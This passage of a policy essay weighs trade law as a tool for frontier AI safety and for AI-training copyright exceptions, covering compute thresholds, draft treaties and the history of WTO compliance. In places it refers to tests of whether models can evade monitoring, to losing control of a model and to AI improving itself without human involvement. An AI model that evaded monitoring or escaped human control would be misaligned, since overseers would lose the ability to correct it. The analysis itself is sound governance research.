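But this lobby is small and divided. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's later proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A government whose developers trail the leaders could easily share that suspicion and see the treaty as a way to keep them behind.

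The lack of private lawsuits need not prevent enforcement. Inspectors enforce the rules for airlines, drug factories and banks without waiting for a plaintiff, and a treaty could require each country to have a regulator with the power to enter a developer's premises. However, TRIPS lets governments decide how much to spend on enforcement, which works because intellectual property owners pay their own lawyers. A safety treaty could not leave that decision to governments, because a country could copy California's law word for word, appoint two inspectors and appear to comply. A panel could compare the statute with the treaty fairly easily, but it would need regular audits to tell whether the inspectors were enforcing it.

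### The time a treaty takes

Governments took more than seven years to negotiate TRIPS, and India did not patent medicines until eleven years after that. Frontier AI changes much faster. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer refines it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI has reduced this figure four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Either way, negotiators who started in 2027 would be writing rules for models that nobody can describe yet.

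TRIPS took so long partly because it involved over a hundred governments and a package that also covered farm goods and textiles. Safety treaties can take less time. Governments began negotiating the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in December 1986 and signed it nine months later. It took effect in January 1989. It also required members to stop importing the chemicals from countries that had not joined, which makes it the best historical counterexample to the claim that trade restrictions cannot serve a safety goal.

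The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Inspectors could identify the ozone-depleting chemicals, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes for them. A developer that had to cancel its next model would have nothing comparable to sell. But frontier training, like the production of those chemicals, involves few producers, so an agreement could start with the few governments that host them. The objection about time is therefore strong against a WTO agreement that needs consensus but weak against a small agreement that others join later. Countries that joined later would have no say in the text, a complaint critics also make about TRIPS.

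### Computation as a weakening trigger

A treaty on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and most laws and proposals do this by the amount of computation used in training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give two reasons for using computation. More of it tends to produce more capable models, and it requires specialised chips that governments can detect and count and that come from a concentrated supply chain. The treaty proposals they review would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all at or below the EU's threshold and well under the 10^26 in American state laws. One would also ban training above 2.5 × 10^25.

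Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these rules assumed developers would keep improving models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. He attributes this to better algorithms.

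Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used alone, and that it had already excluded an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face from the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible.

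Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a while. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise a treaty's threshold every couple of months, but trade treaties are badly suited to that, since WTO members have amended TRIPS once in thirty years. A lower threshold would also cover many more companies, most of them with no dangerous models.

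In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the LessWrong forum, the user backslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that verify computation, because dangerous models may soon need so few chips that nobody would notice the training. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26 operations, even with the latest improvements. If that is right, computation still distinguishes the most capable models for now, but by a shrinking margin.

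Pretraining loss looks like a possible but incomplete replacement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but shows that loss misses some differences in capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. A limit on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring other safety risks.

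Anthropic would instead combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring. In September it had also proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and that independent auditors check the figures. Regulators could then cap the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. All of these measures require someone inside the company, whereas a government can estimate computation partly from chip sales and electricity use.

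A treaty does not strictly need a numerical threshold. TRIPS protects "original" works and forbids "unreasonable" prejudice, and courts decide what those words mean. A safety treaty could cover any developer with large AI revenue, as California's heavier duties do, or let a committee name the companies. Either approach would hold up better than a threshold based on a single training run. Both would miss a secret project or a small firm with an unusually good algorithm, and courts would have no earlier cases to guide them.

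### Harm that compensation cannot repair

If Japan kept an unlawful copyright exception for two extra years, someone could roughly estimate the lost royalties, and Japan could pay them. But suppose a country let a developer keep a dangerous model on poorly protected servers, and a foreign government complained to the WTO. At least 29 months could pass before any penalty. If thieves copied the model in the third month, no later change in the law would get the copy back. The size of a WTO penalty also depends on trade losses, and a stolen model may cause none until someone uses it.

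This delay affects disputes between governments, but a treaty can also require governments to give their own authorities fast powers. Article 50 of TRIPS requires governments to let judges order prompt measures to prevent an infringement, if necessary without first hearing the other side. A safety treaty could require governments to let their regulators halt a training run, or order a company to secure a model, within days. The treaty's slower dispute procedure would then be used to check that these powers exist.

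That solution works only if the host government wants to use its powers. If it wants to protect its developer instead, foreign governments have to wait again. Trade remedies could still work for duties where late compliance does limited harm, such as publishing a safety framework, but they are much less suited to duties to secure a model or keep it under control.

### Clauses that protect source code

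Trade agreements can also limit what a safety regulator may ask for. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding access to a foreign company's source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling its software. Companies wanted such clauses because they feared that governments, especially China's, would pass their code to local competitors. The trans-Pacific CPTPP has a narrower version that covers only mass-market software, excludes critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms.

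The clauses contain exceptions. The North American agreement lets regulators and courts obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they keep it secret. The 2020 trade deal between Britain and the EU has an exception for regulators who protect people's safety online. These exceptions would cover an inquiry after an accident. A rule requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before each release would be harder to defend, because a company could argue that a routine check is not "specific". Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, and a government that made this a condition of sale would face the same argument.

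It is unclear how much of an AI system the clauses protect. A model's parameters are not source code in the ordinary sense, since no programmer wrote them. The training code is source code, but the clauses protect software that the developer sells, and the developer does not sell its training code. A regulator could also learn a lot by testing the model or reading the company's records, without seeing any code.

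The clauses protect foreign companies, so they would not stop the United States from inspecting Anthropic or OpenAI. They also apply only between countries that have agreed to them. No trade agreement between the EU and the United States contains one, so an American developer could not invoke one if the European Commission requested its source code, as the AI Act allows. They matter most to a middle-sized country that buys American models and has signed a deal with Washington, as Malaysia and Indonesia have.

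American policy on source-code rules has gone back and forth. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for them in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The text that about eighty members published in July 2024 has no such rules. Since 2025, American bilateral deals have included them again.

### Technical-barriers law

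The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could restrain a safety regulator more broadly, at least for goods that contain AI. A government that plans a new technical regulation must normally notify other members, consider their comments and allow about six months between publishing the rule and applying it. It can skip the waiting period if a safety problem is urgent. These steps make it harder to use safety as an excuse for protectionism, and they would delay a careful regulator only slightly.

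Governments already notify AI measures to the committee that runs the agreement, as Azevedo describes in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024). Azevedo thinks the WTO could offer AI regulation binding rules backed by a dispute procedure, which other international bodies do not offer. Members have yet to agree on what counts as AI and whether the agreement covers it.

The agreement also requires governments to base their regulations on international standards where these exist, which can make a voluntary standard close to binding. The EU, for example, had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, which kept Peru from selling a related Pacific fish under that name. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, allowed names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the Appellate Body ruled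 that the EU should have based its law on the standard.

For AI safety, this could work against stricter rules. If an international standard required developers to test their models once a year and the EU required a test before every release, a complainant could argue that the EU should have followed the standard. The agreement lets each member choose its own level of safety, so the EU could answer that annual tests would not achieve the level it has chosen, and under the sardines ruling the complainant would have to prove otherwise. The EU would have a good chance of winning, but it would have to defend being stricter, whereas under TRIPS a country can be challenged only for protecting authors too little.

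The agreement also limits regulations without requiring any, so on its own it cannot close the gap that a developer might exploit.

### Standards and mutual recognition instead

Supporters of trade machinery can reply that common rules could spread through the same agreement without a new treaty. Engineers would write standards, governments would copy them into law, and WTO members would have to justify departing from them. By mid-2024, according to Azevedo, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main industrial standards bodies, had published 31 standards and was drafting 36 more. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had published over a hundred. A country without the expertise to write its own frontier law could adopt one of these standards, much as smaller countries copy clauses in trade agreements.

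Mutual recognition would let governments accept each other's inspections while keeping different laws. Medicines offer a useful precedent because drug inspectors examine how a factory works as well as the pills it makes, and safety rules on AI training also regulate a process. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's factory inspections, but their regulators did not trust each other enough to do so. The two sides revised the agreement in 2017, and American regulators finished approving their counterparts in every EU country in 2019. The arrangement now avoids duplicate inspections, but it took two decades, even though both governments had regulated medicines for generations.

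AI regulators have less to build on because nobody has a reliable test of whether a frontier model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods and says nobody can yet show that they would hold up in stronger models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Scholefield and colleagues cite the institute's earlier warning that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe.

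Governments could still start by recognising audits of computer security and company governance, for which auditors have established methods, and leave model tests for later. That would produce some common rules fairly soon, but not the ones that matter most if a developer loses control of a model.

### Two draft treaties

Other writers have skipped trade law and drafted agreements specifically for AI. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. It would stop development until researchers can make such systems safe, which might take decades. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty that would let development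 continue under close oversight.

| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations; needs approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Allowed, with strict oversight above a computation threshold |
| Research | Bans work on better AI algorithms and on anything that would undermine monitoring | No general ban |
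| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, interviews, whistleblowers | Audits of models, information security and company governance |
| Who decides | A council that starts with the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes, which could pause a project |
| Trade measures | Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions | Not the main lever |

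Under the institute's agreement, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and technical controls built into the chips might later replace some of the inspectors.

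Anthropic's figures do not yet undermine this plan, because training runs somewhat below 10^26 would still far exceed its ceiling, which is a hundredth of the American threshold. Better algorithms would eventually bring dangerous models under the ceiling, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which they think makes monitoring practical. The research restriction would still be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Patent law under TRIPS does nearly the opposite, rewarding inventors for publishing what they find.

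In the Uruguay Round, rich countries gave up textile quotas to win signatures. Scher and colleagues would instead mostly deny non-members the chips that frontier training needs, then add sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort let members disrupt a dangerous project by other means. They also suggest rewarding members with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Blocking chip exports would ordinarily breach WTO rules, so members would have to rely on the security exception, which lets a state depart from trade rules to protect its essential security interests.

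The conditional treaty requires much less of governments, but its power to impose a pause depends on the quality of the audits. One researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help someone make a weapon. Others want developers to prove that their models are safe. When the evidence is this uncertain, the side that bears the burden of proof will often lose, as the United States did over its exemption for bars and shops.

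Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The conditional treaty probably lacks it too, since neither the United States nor China has offered to let foreign institutes stop its companies' training runs.

### Whether the host countries want a rule

The governments that demanded TRIPS were home to the world's leading film, software and medicine companies. The loudest demands for frontier AI safety rules come mostly from governments with few leading developers. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, and nobody else has enough market power to force a safety treaty on either country.

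In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Such a law would give the US government something to ask of other countries, but while the government relies on its own companies' promises, it can hardly demand more from foreign companies.

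At a summit a few days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity. The two governments also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Neither seems to have made the tariffs depend on the AI channel, but the summit shows that they can negotiate over trade and AI safety together.

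The best reply to the sceptics is that a host country may refuse to act alone and still accept a rule that binds its rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would lose its lead over China after pausing for about six months, so a unilateral pause would gain very little time. Amodei reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety and to keep its export controls on chips. These aims are in tension, since China would have to accept safety limits from a government that is trying to slow its AI industry. Under those conditions the two countries could report incidents, but it is much harder to imagine them inspecting each other's data centres.

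Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wants it to set speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and to control the pace of frontier development more broadly. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Karpf, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, in September. The executives are asking mainly for American legislation, which could become the model for a treaty, as American patent and copyright law did for TRIPS.

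Diplomats have already produced some agreements on AI. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted the first binding one, a framework convention. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its first signatories included the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, according to Azevedo. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the UN's Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of shared principles.

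Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on keeping AI under human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public can trust that AI serves good ends. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

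Most of these guardrails are goals, and a panel could not judge whether a country had met them. The duty to report incidents is the exception. More precise rules may follow, because Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. These would not automatically count as international standards under the technical-barriers agreement. In its 2012 ruling on dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to every WTO member. Britain would therefore have to take its text to an organisation such as ISO before any government could rely on it in a trade dispute.

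## Do governments change their laws when they lose an intellectual property dispute?

People who trust trade enforcement expect a government that loses a TRIPS case to change its law within about fifteen months, the treaty's guideline, even if nobody threatens it. They argue that every government wins some cases and loses others, so each has an interest in obeying the rulings. Sceptics expect a government to comply when doing so is easy or the winner can hurt it, and otherwise to stall or pay compensation.

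Both sides would predict that a small country will fix a minor rule after losing a dispute. They disagree about whether a large country will change a law that its own industries want to keep. The United States would be in that position if a panel ruled against fair use for AI training.

### The decided cases

Between 1998 and 2009, governments lost seven disputes that were mainly about TRIPS. The table also includes two later disputes, one in which the ruling never became binding and one that the defending government won.

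| Dispute and year of final ruling | What the ruling faulted | What the loser did | Time from ruling to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v India, 1998 | No secure way to file patent applications for medicines during India's transition period | Passed a law that created one | 14 months |
| EU v Canada, 2000 | The stockpiling exception for generic drugs | Repealed it | 6 months |
| EU v United States, 2000 | The music exemption for bars, restaurants and shops | Paid for three years and kept the law | No change after 26 years |
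| United States v Canada, 2000 | Older patents that lasted less than twenty years from filing | Amended its patent law | 9 months |
| EU v United States, 2002 | Section 211, a law on trademarks that Cuba had confiscated | Amended it in 2024 | Almost 23 years |
| United States and Australia v EU, 2005 | Barriers to registering foreign food names | Replaced its regulation | 11 months |
| United States v China, 2009 | No copyright for works the censors had not approved, and rules on selling seized counterfeits | Amended its copyright law and customs rules | 12 months |
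| Qatar v Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | Appealed to the defunct Appellate Body; Qatar later dropped the case | No binding ruling |
| Four countries v Australia, 2018 and 2020 | Nothing; Australia's plain packaging for tobacco complied | Nothing | None needed |

Governments changed their laws in five of the seven disputes they lost, taking about ten months on average. The United States lost the other two, and in both cases changing the law required an act of Congress. Measured from the first complaint, four of the five changes took between 26 and 35 months, and the EU's took almost seven years.

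India is the best evidence that governments change their laws after losing a dispute. Its government tried to set up the patent filing system by emergency decree at the end of 1994, but the decree lapsed and Parliament never passed the replacement bill. After the WTO ruled against India, Parliament passed a similar measure. Canada's compliance within six months is weaker evidence because its stockpiling exception depended on a regulation that the cabinet could repeal by itself.

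Some of the changes were small. China deleted the sentence that denied copyright to unapproved works but kept censoring films and books. The United States had cared more about its claim that China set the threshold for prosecuting pirates too high, but it lost that claim for lack of evidence. The EU and China both announced that they had complied. The winners expressed doubts but did not take either case further.

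All seven losses were about the text of a law or regulation, whereas the Saudi case was about officials' failure to act. That makes it the closest to a dispute over frontier safety, where a country might have a good statute but no inspectors to enforce it. The panel agreed with Qatar, but the case ended only after the two governments restored diplomatic relations. The EU has since won a case against China over orders that Chinese courts issue in patent disputes, and it was still monitoring China's implementation early this year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU challenges Chinese patent court powers in pivotal WTO dispute* (2026).

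### Cases that settled

Many governments changed their laws before any panel ruled. Of the 34 intellectual property complaints filed under TRIPS by the end of 2016, 13 ended in an agreed solution, according to the list in Reich (2017), *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*. That is about twice the settlement rate Reich finds for WTO disputes in general.

The thirteen complaints targeted nine countries, and the United States brought all but one of the complaints. Portugal lengthened its patent term within four months of the complaint. Japan took about a year to extend protection for foreign sound recordings back to 1946, and Ireland took three years to pass a new copyright act. Pakistan, Sweden, Denmark and Greece also changed their laws or enforcement.

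Brazil changed its law the least. The United States had objected to a clause that let Brazil license a patent to others if the owner did not make the product in Brazil. The United States withdrew the case in 2001 in return for a promise of advance notice before Brazil used the clause against an American patent, and Brazil kept the clause. Argentina conceded some points in 2002 and left others unresolved.

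Settlements like these support the view that disputes change national laws, since a threat of litigation was enough. But American officials were also pressing many of these governments through Special 301, so it is hard to know which pressure worked. Most of the breaches were also obvious from the text. TRIPS requires patents to last twenty years, and Portugal's did not. A government accused over an AI training exception could deny breaking any rule, so it would have less reason to give in early.

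### Compliance rates across the WTO

Reich estimates that losing governments comply about 80% of the time, based on 141 disputes from 1995 to 2015 in which the WTO found at least one violation. Reich counted a dispute as non-compliance if the winner asked for permission to retaliate, which happened in 27 of them. Reich did not check what each government did.

This measure misses some failures. The EU never asked to retaliate over Havana Club, so the dispute counts as a success even though the United States had left the law unchanged for thirteen years by the end of the period. Reich's method gives a compliance rate of 86% for the seven TRIPS losses alone, while the table shows that 71% of the losing governments changed their laws on time. Reich acknowledges that winners sometimes hold back for political reasons, but thinks late compliance after a retaliation request may offset these cases.

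The failures are concentrated in a few countries. Of the 38 requests to retaliate, 26 were against the United States and six against the EU. More than a third of the complainants that beat the United States asked to retaliate, compared with only one of the 52 that won against developing countries. Nobody had asked to retaliate against China, which had lost several cases by then.

The strongest economies disobey rulings most often, as sceptics predicted, but even the United States complied with most of them. The rulings it did not comply with matter more for AI, because so much frontier training happens there.

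Reich also suspects that losers use the procedure to gain time. When a winner thinks the loser's new law is inadequate, it can ask a second panel to check. These panels found incomplete compliance in 33 of 36 cases, which is too one-sided to reflect honest disagreement about what the rulings meant. Losers benefit from delay because WTO remedies do not cover past harm.

A more hopeful theory is that governments use WTO disputes to find out what complicated rules mean, rather than to enforce them. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) compared the two theories using cases from 1995 to 2006. They modelled each dispute as a series of decisions in which governments anticipate each other's next move. The results favoured the theory that disputes clarify rules.

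If they are right, a ruling on AI training could be useful even with little threat behind it, because governments do not know how the three-step test applies. Countries that have not yet legislated could take the ruling into account. It would have less effect on a country that already knows it is in breach and prefers to stay that way.

### Havana Club

In 1998 Congress passed Section 211, which barred American courts from recognising rights in trademarks that Cuba had confiscated, unless the original owner agreed. It mattered most for Havana Club rum, which a Cuban state company sells with the French group Pernod Ricard and whose name Bacardi also claims. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that a country may refuse to recognise confiscated trademarks, but that Section 211 treated Cuban and other foreign owners worse than Americans.

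The United States and the EU extended the deadline several times, until 2005. Some members of Congress wanted to repeal the section, which would have helped Pernod Ricard, and others wanted to apply it to owners of every nationality, which would have helped Bacardi. Congress chose the second option in December 2024, when the *No Stolen Trademarks Honored in America Act of 2023* deleted the words "by a designated national", which had aimed the section at Cubans. The Act also extended the ban on courts to federal agencies.

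Cuba's Ministry of Foreign Affairs protested in *United States opens up the way to the theft of Cuban trademarks* that the new law widened a provision the WTO had already faulted. The law did widen it, but may still comply with the ruling, which was about discrimination. A government can end discrimination by giving everyone the same unfavorable treatment. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the December 19, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) no longer includes the case among the old disputes on which the United States reported.

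The EU won the case but waited almost 23 years for a new law, which left the EU company worse off. The same could happen to a government that challenges an AI training exception because only local authors can opt out. The losing country could comply by abolishing the opt-out for everyone.

### What the music exemption cost the United States

The US exemption for bars, restaurants and shops is the only copyright exception that a WTO panel has ruled against, so its aftermath is the best guide to a case about AI training. An arbitrator gave the United States until 27 July 2001 to comply, but Congress did not change the law. It had passed the exemption in the same act that lengthened copyright by twenty years, so repealing it would have meant reopening a bargain between restaurant owners and the music and film industries.

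In *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act*, the economist Gene Grossman and the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis suspect that American songwriters and publishers lost far more from the exemption than Europeans did. If so, Congress was unlikely to change the law for European songwriters when it would not do so for American ones.

In July 2001 the two governments asked WTO arbitrators to work out how much the EU was losing each year. No WTO members had used this form of arbitration before. Neither side could appeal the result.

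Both governments estimated the loss much as they had before the panel. The EU multiplied the number of newly exempt bars and restaurants that played music by the licensing societies' published fees and arrived at $25,486,974 a year. It argued that accepting anything less would amount to tolerating piracy.

The United States again started with the royalties that American societies had paid to Europeans and, after deductions, estimated the Europeans' loss at between $446,000 and $733,000. It argued that the societies had left most restaurants unlicensed because pursuing them would have cost more than it earned. It also argued that Europeans had lost only what the societies would have passed on to them after deducting the societies' costs.

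The arbitrators accepted both arguments, but not all of the American deductions. They calculated their own figure:

1. They averaged the royalties that ASCAP and BMI had distributed to European right holders in 1996, 1997 and 1998.
2. They removed royalties from other kinds of user, such as radio stations, airlines and sports stadiums.
3. They removed royalties for music from CDs and other sources that the exemption did not cover.
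4. They kept only the share that came from businesses the 1998 law had newly exempted.
5. They added growth up to 23 July 2001, when the governments referred the matter to them.

The arbitrators put the EU's loss at $1.1 million a year, about 4% of what it had claimed. They counted the royalties that Europeans would have received if the law had not changed, based on payments from the minority of businesses that had held licences, rather than what every bar playing their music owed. This fits poorly with the panel's ruling, which condemned the exemption because so many businesses could use it.

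Grossman and Mavroidis defend the principle. They see TRIPS as a way to give creators enough income to keep creating, and they argue that a songwriter deciding whether to write in 1997 could only have expected income based on what the societies were actually collecting. Collecting from every bar, in their view, would also have cost the world more than it gained. A songwriter might answer that the low collection rate was part of the problem. The EU could have made that argument by claiming that American enforcement breached TRIPS, but it did not, so the arbitrators assumed that enforcement was lawful.

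Grossman and Mavroidis are more critical of the evidence and the dates. The arbitrators had asked ASCAP and BMI for their actual figures. BMI sent some information with conditions attached, and the arbitrators left it out of the record. Grossman and Mavroidis think the arbitrators should have delayed the award until they had proper data. They also think the award should have counted losses before July 2001. Counting from January 1999, when the exemption took effect, would have added about $2.7 million at the same yearly rate.

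In January 2002 the EU asked for permission to retaliate by charging a fee to Americans who wanted European customs officers to stop pirated goods. The United States objected, and the two sides resumed negotiations. In June 2003 they announced a temporary arrangement in which the United States paid a lump sum of $3.3 million, three times the yearly award, into a fund for European collecting societies. The arrangement covered the period up to 20 December 2004, according to a US status report published by the WTO.

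The exemption is still law, and the United States regularly reports on it to the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, where all members meet to oversee disputes. In July 2026, the United States submitted the 247th addendum to its status report. The EU replied, "We would like to resolve this case as soon as possible", according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

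The uncompensated loss since December 2004 comes to about $24 million, at $1.1 million a year without growth or interest. That is less than the EU had claimed for a single year. The EU could ask again for permission to retaliate, but a penalty of this size would barely cover the cost of administering it. Supporters of the system can say that 26 years of reports show that the US still accepts the ruling, but accepting it has cost the US very little.

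### An illustration: pricing an AI training exception

The same method would produce very different awards for AI training depending on when a country passed its exception. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose a country allows developers to train on any published work without paying, and loses a WTO case to the EU. Twenty developers there train on European works, and a full licence would cost each of them $25 million a year. By the EU's method in the music case, the loss is $500 million a year. The arbitrators' method begins instead with the licence fees that Europeans were receiving before the exception:

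| Step | Exception passed before a licensing market developed | Exception passed after a licensing market developed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly licence income from the country, averaged over the three previous years | $10 million | $400 million |
| Keep the half that came from AI developers | $5 million | $200 million |
| Keep the 60% that paid for training and not for other uses, such as displaying articles in a chatbot's answers | $3 million | $120 million |
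| Keep the 80% that came from developers the exception now frees from paying | $2.4 million | $96 million |
| Add 25% for growth up to the arbitration | $3 million | $120 million |

The developers copy the same works in both columns, and the percentages are the same. The award is forty times larger in the second column only because the market was forty times larger when the law changed. A government that expects to lose at the WTO therefore does better by passing its exception early, before authors and publishers have much income to lose.

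Japan passed Article 30-4 in 2018, before the wave of licensing deals that the Copyright Alliance describes began at the end of 2022, though probably not to limit what it might owe in a dispute. If arbitrators followed the music award exactly, Japan might owe close to nothing, even if a panel found that the article conflicted with a normal market.

Arbitrators could depart from it by estimating what Japanese developers would now be paying if the exception had never existed, using American and European deals as evidence. That would bring the early award much closer to the late one. The growth step also gives them some discretion, since sales of training licences have grown much faster than the 25% in the table.

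The American argument about collection costs would be weaker too. A society had to find and bill hundreds of thousands of bars, but a news publisher needs to negotiate with only a few large developers. A newspaper group may therefore be able to collect close to what it is owed, while a blogger or a little-known novelist could realistically collect far less.

Even a penalty of $120 million a year might not persuade a government to repeal the exception. If the exception saves twenty developers $25 million each, the country would give up $500 million in savings to avoid a penalty about a quarter that size.

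### Cross-retaliation by Antigua and Brazil

A small country can do little damage to a large one by taxing the larger country's exports, so cross-retaliation matters most to small countries that win disputes. In 2000, after the EU lost a case over banana imports, Ecuador became the first country allowed to retaliate by suspending intellectual property rights. It never did so, and the EU agreed to change its import rules in 2001.

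Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of under 100,000 people, had online betting sites that served Americans. It complained in 2003 that American laws against online betting broke a US promise to open its market for gambling services. The Appellate Body ruled mostly in Antigua's favour in 2005, and a second panel found in 2007 that the United States had not complied.

Antigua asked to retaliate against the United States by $3.44 billion a year, while the United States argued for $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the limit at $21 million a year, because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only online betting on horse races. They accepted that tariffs on American goods would mainly hurt Antiguans, so they allowed Antigua to suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to that limit.

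Antigua obtained formal authorisation in January 2013 and discussed a state-approved website selling American films, music and software. Washington called the idea government-authorised piracy and warned that it would end any chance of a settlement. Antigua never opened the site. Other countries could have blocked its sales, and American tourists were worth more to the island than $21 million a year.

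The United States never opened its gambling market and instead began to withdraw its promise to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* notes that the withdrawal would not take effect until Washington had settled with Antigua. Years after the authorisation, Antigua's ministers were still asking for compensation. If Antigua's loss has stayed at $21 million a year, it now totals about $400 million since the award.

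Brazil did much better. It had won a case in 2005 against American subsidies to cotton growers, and in August 2009 arbitrators let it retaliate, partly through measures against intellectual property. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs from 7 April, worth $591 million. It also proposed $238 million of measures against intellectual property, including ending some patents early, which gave American drug, film and software companies a stake in the cotton dispute.

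The United States made an offer days before the tariffs were due, and Brazil never imposed them or suspended any patent. Under an agreement in June, the United States paid $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers while it waited for Congress to rewrite the farm law. The United States stopped paying in 2013. After Congress changed the cotton programme, the United States settled the dispute in October 2014 with a final payment of $300 million, which brought Brazil's total to about $800 million.

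Intellectual property was the smaller part of Brazil's threat, so it cannot fully explain the result. But the two cases suggest that cross-retaliation needs the advantages Brazil had and Antigua lacked, which were a large market, a generic drug industry that could have used the suspended patents, and a published date for retaliation. A country like India could make a similar threat, but most countries that might object to American AI training rules could not.

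Even Brazil got mostly money at first, and the United States kept subsidising its growers during the four years it paid. It had also paid and kept the music exemption. If a government won a case against fair use, it might get a payment for its authors while American developers continued training as before.

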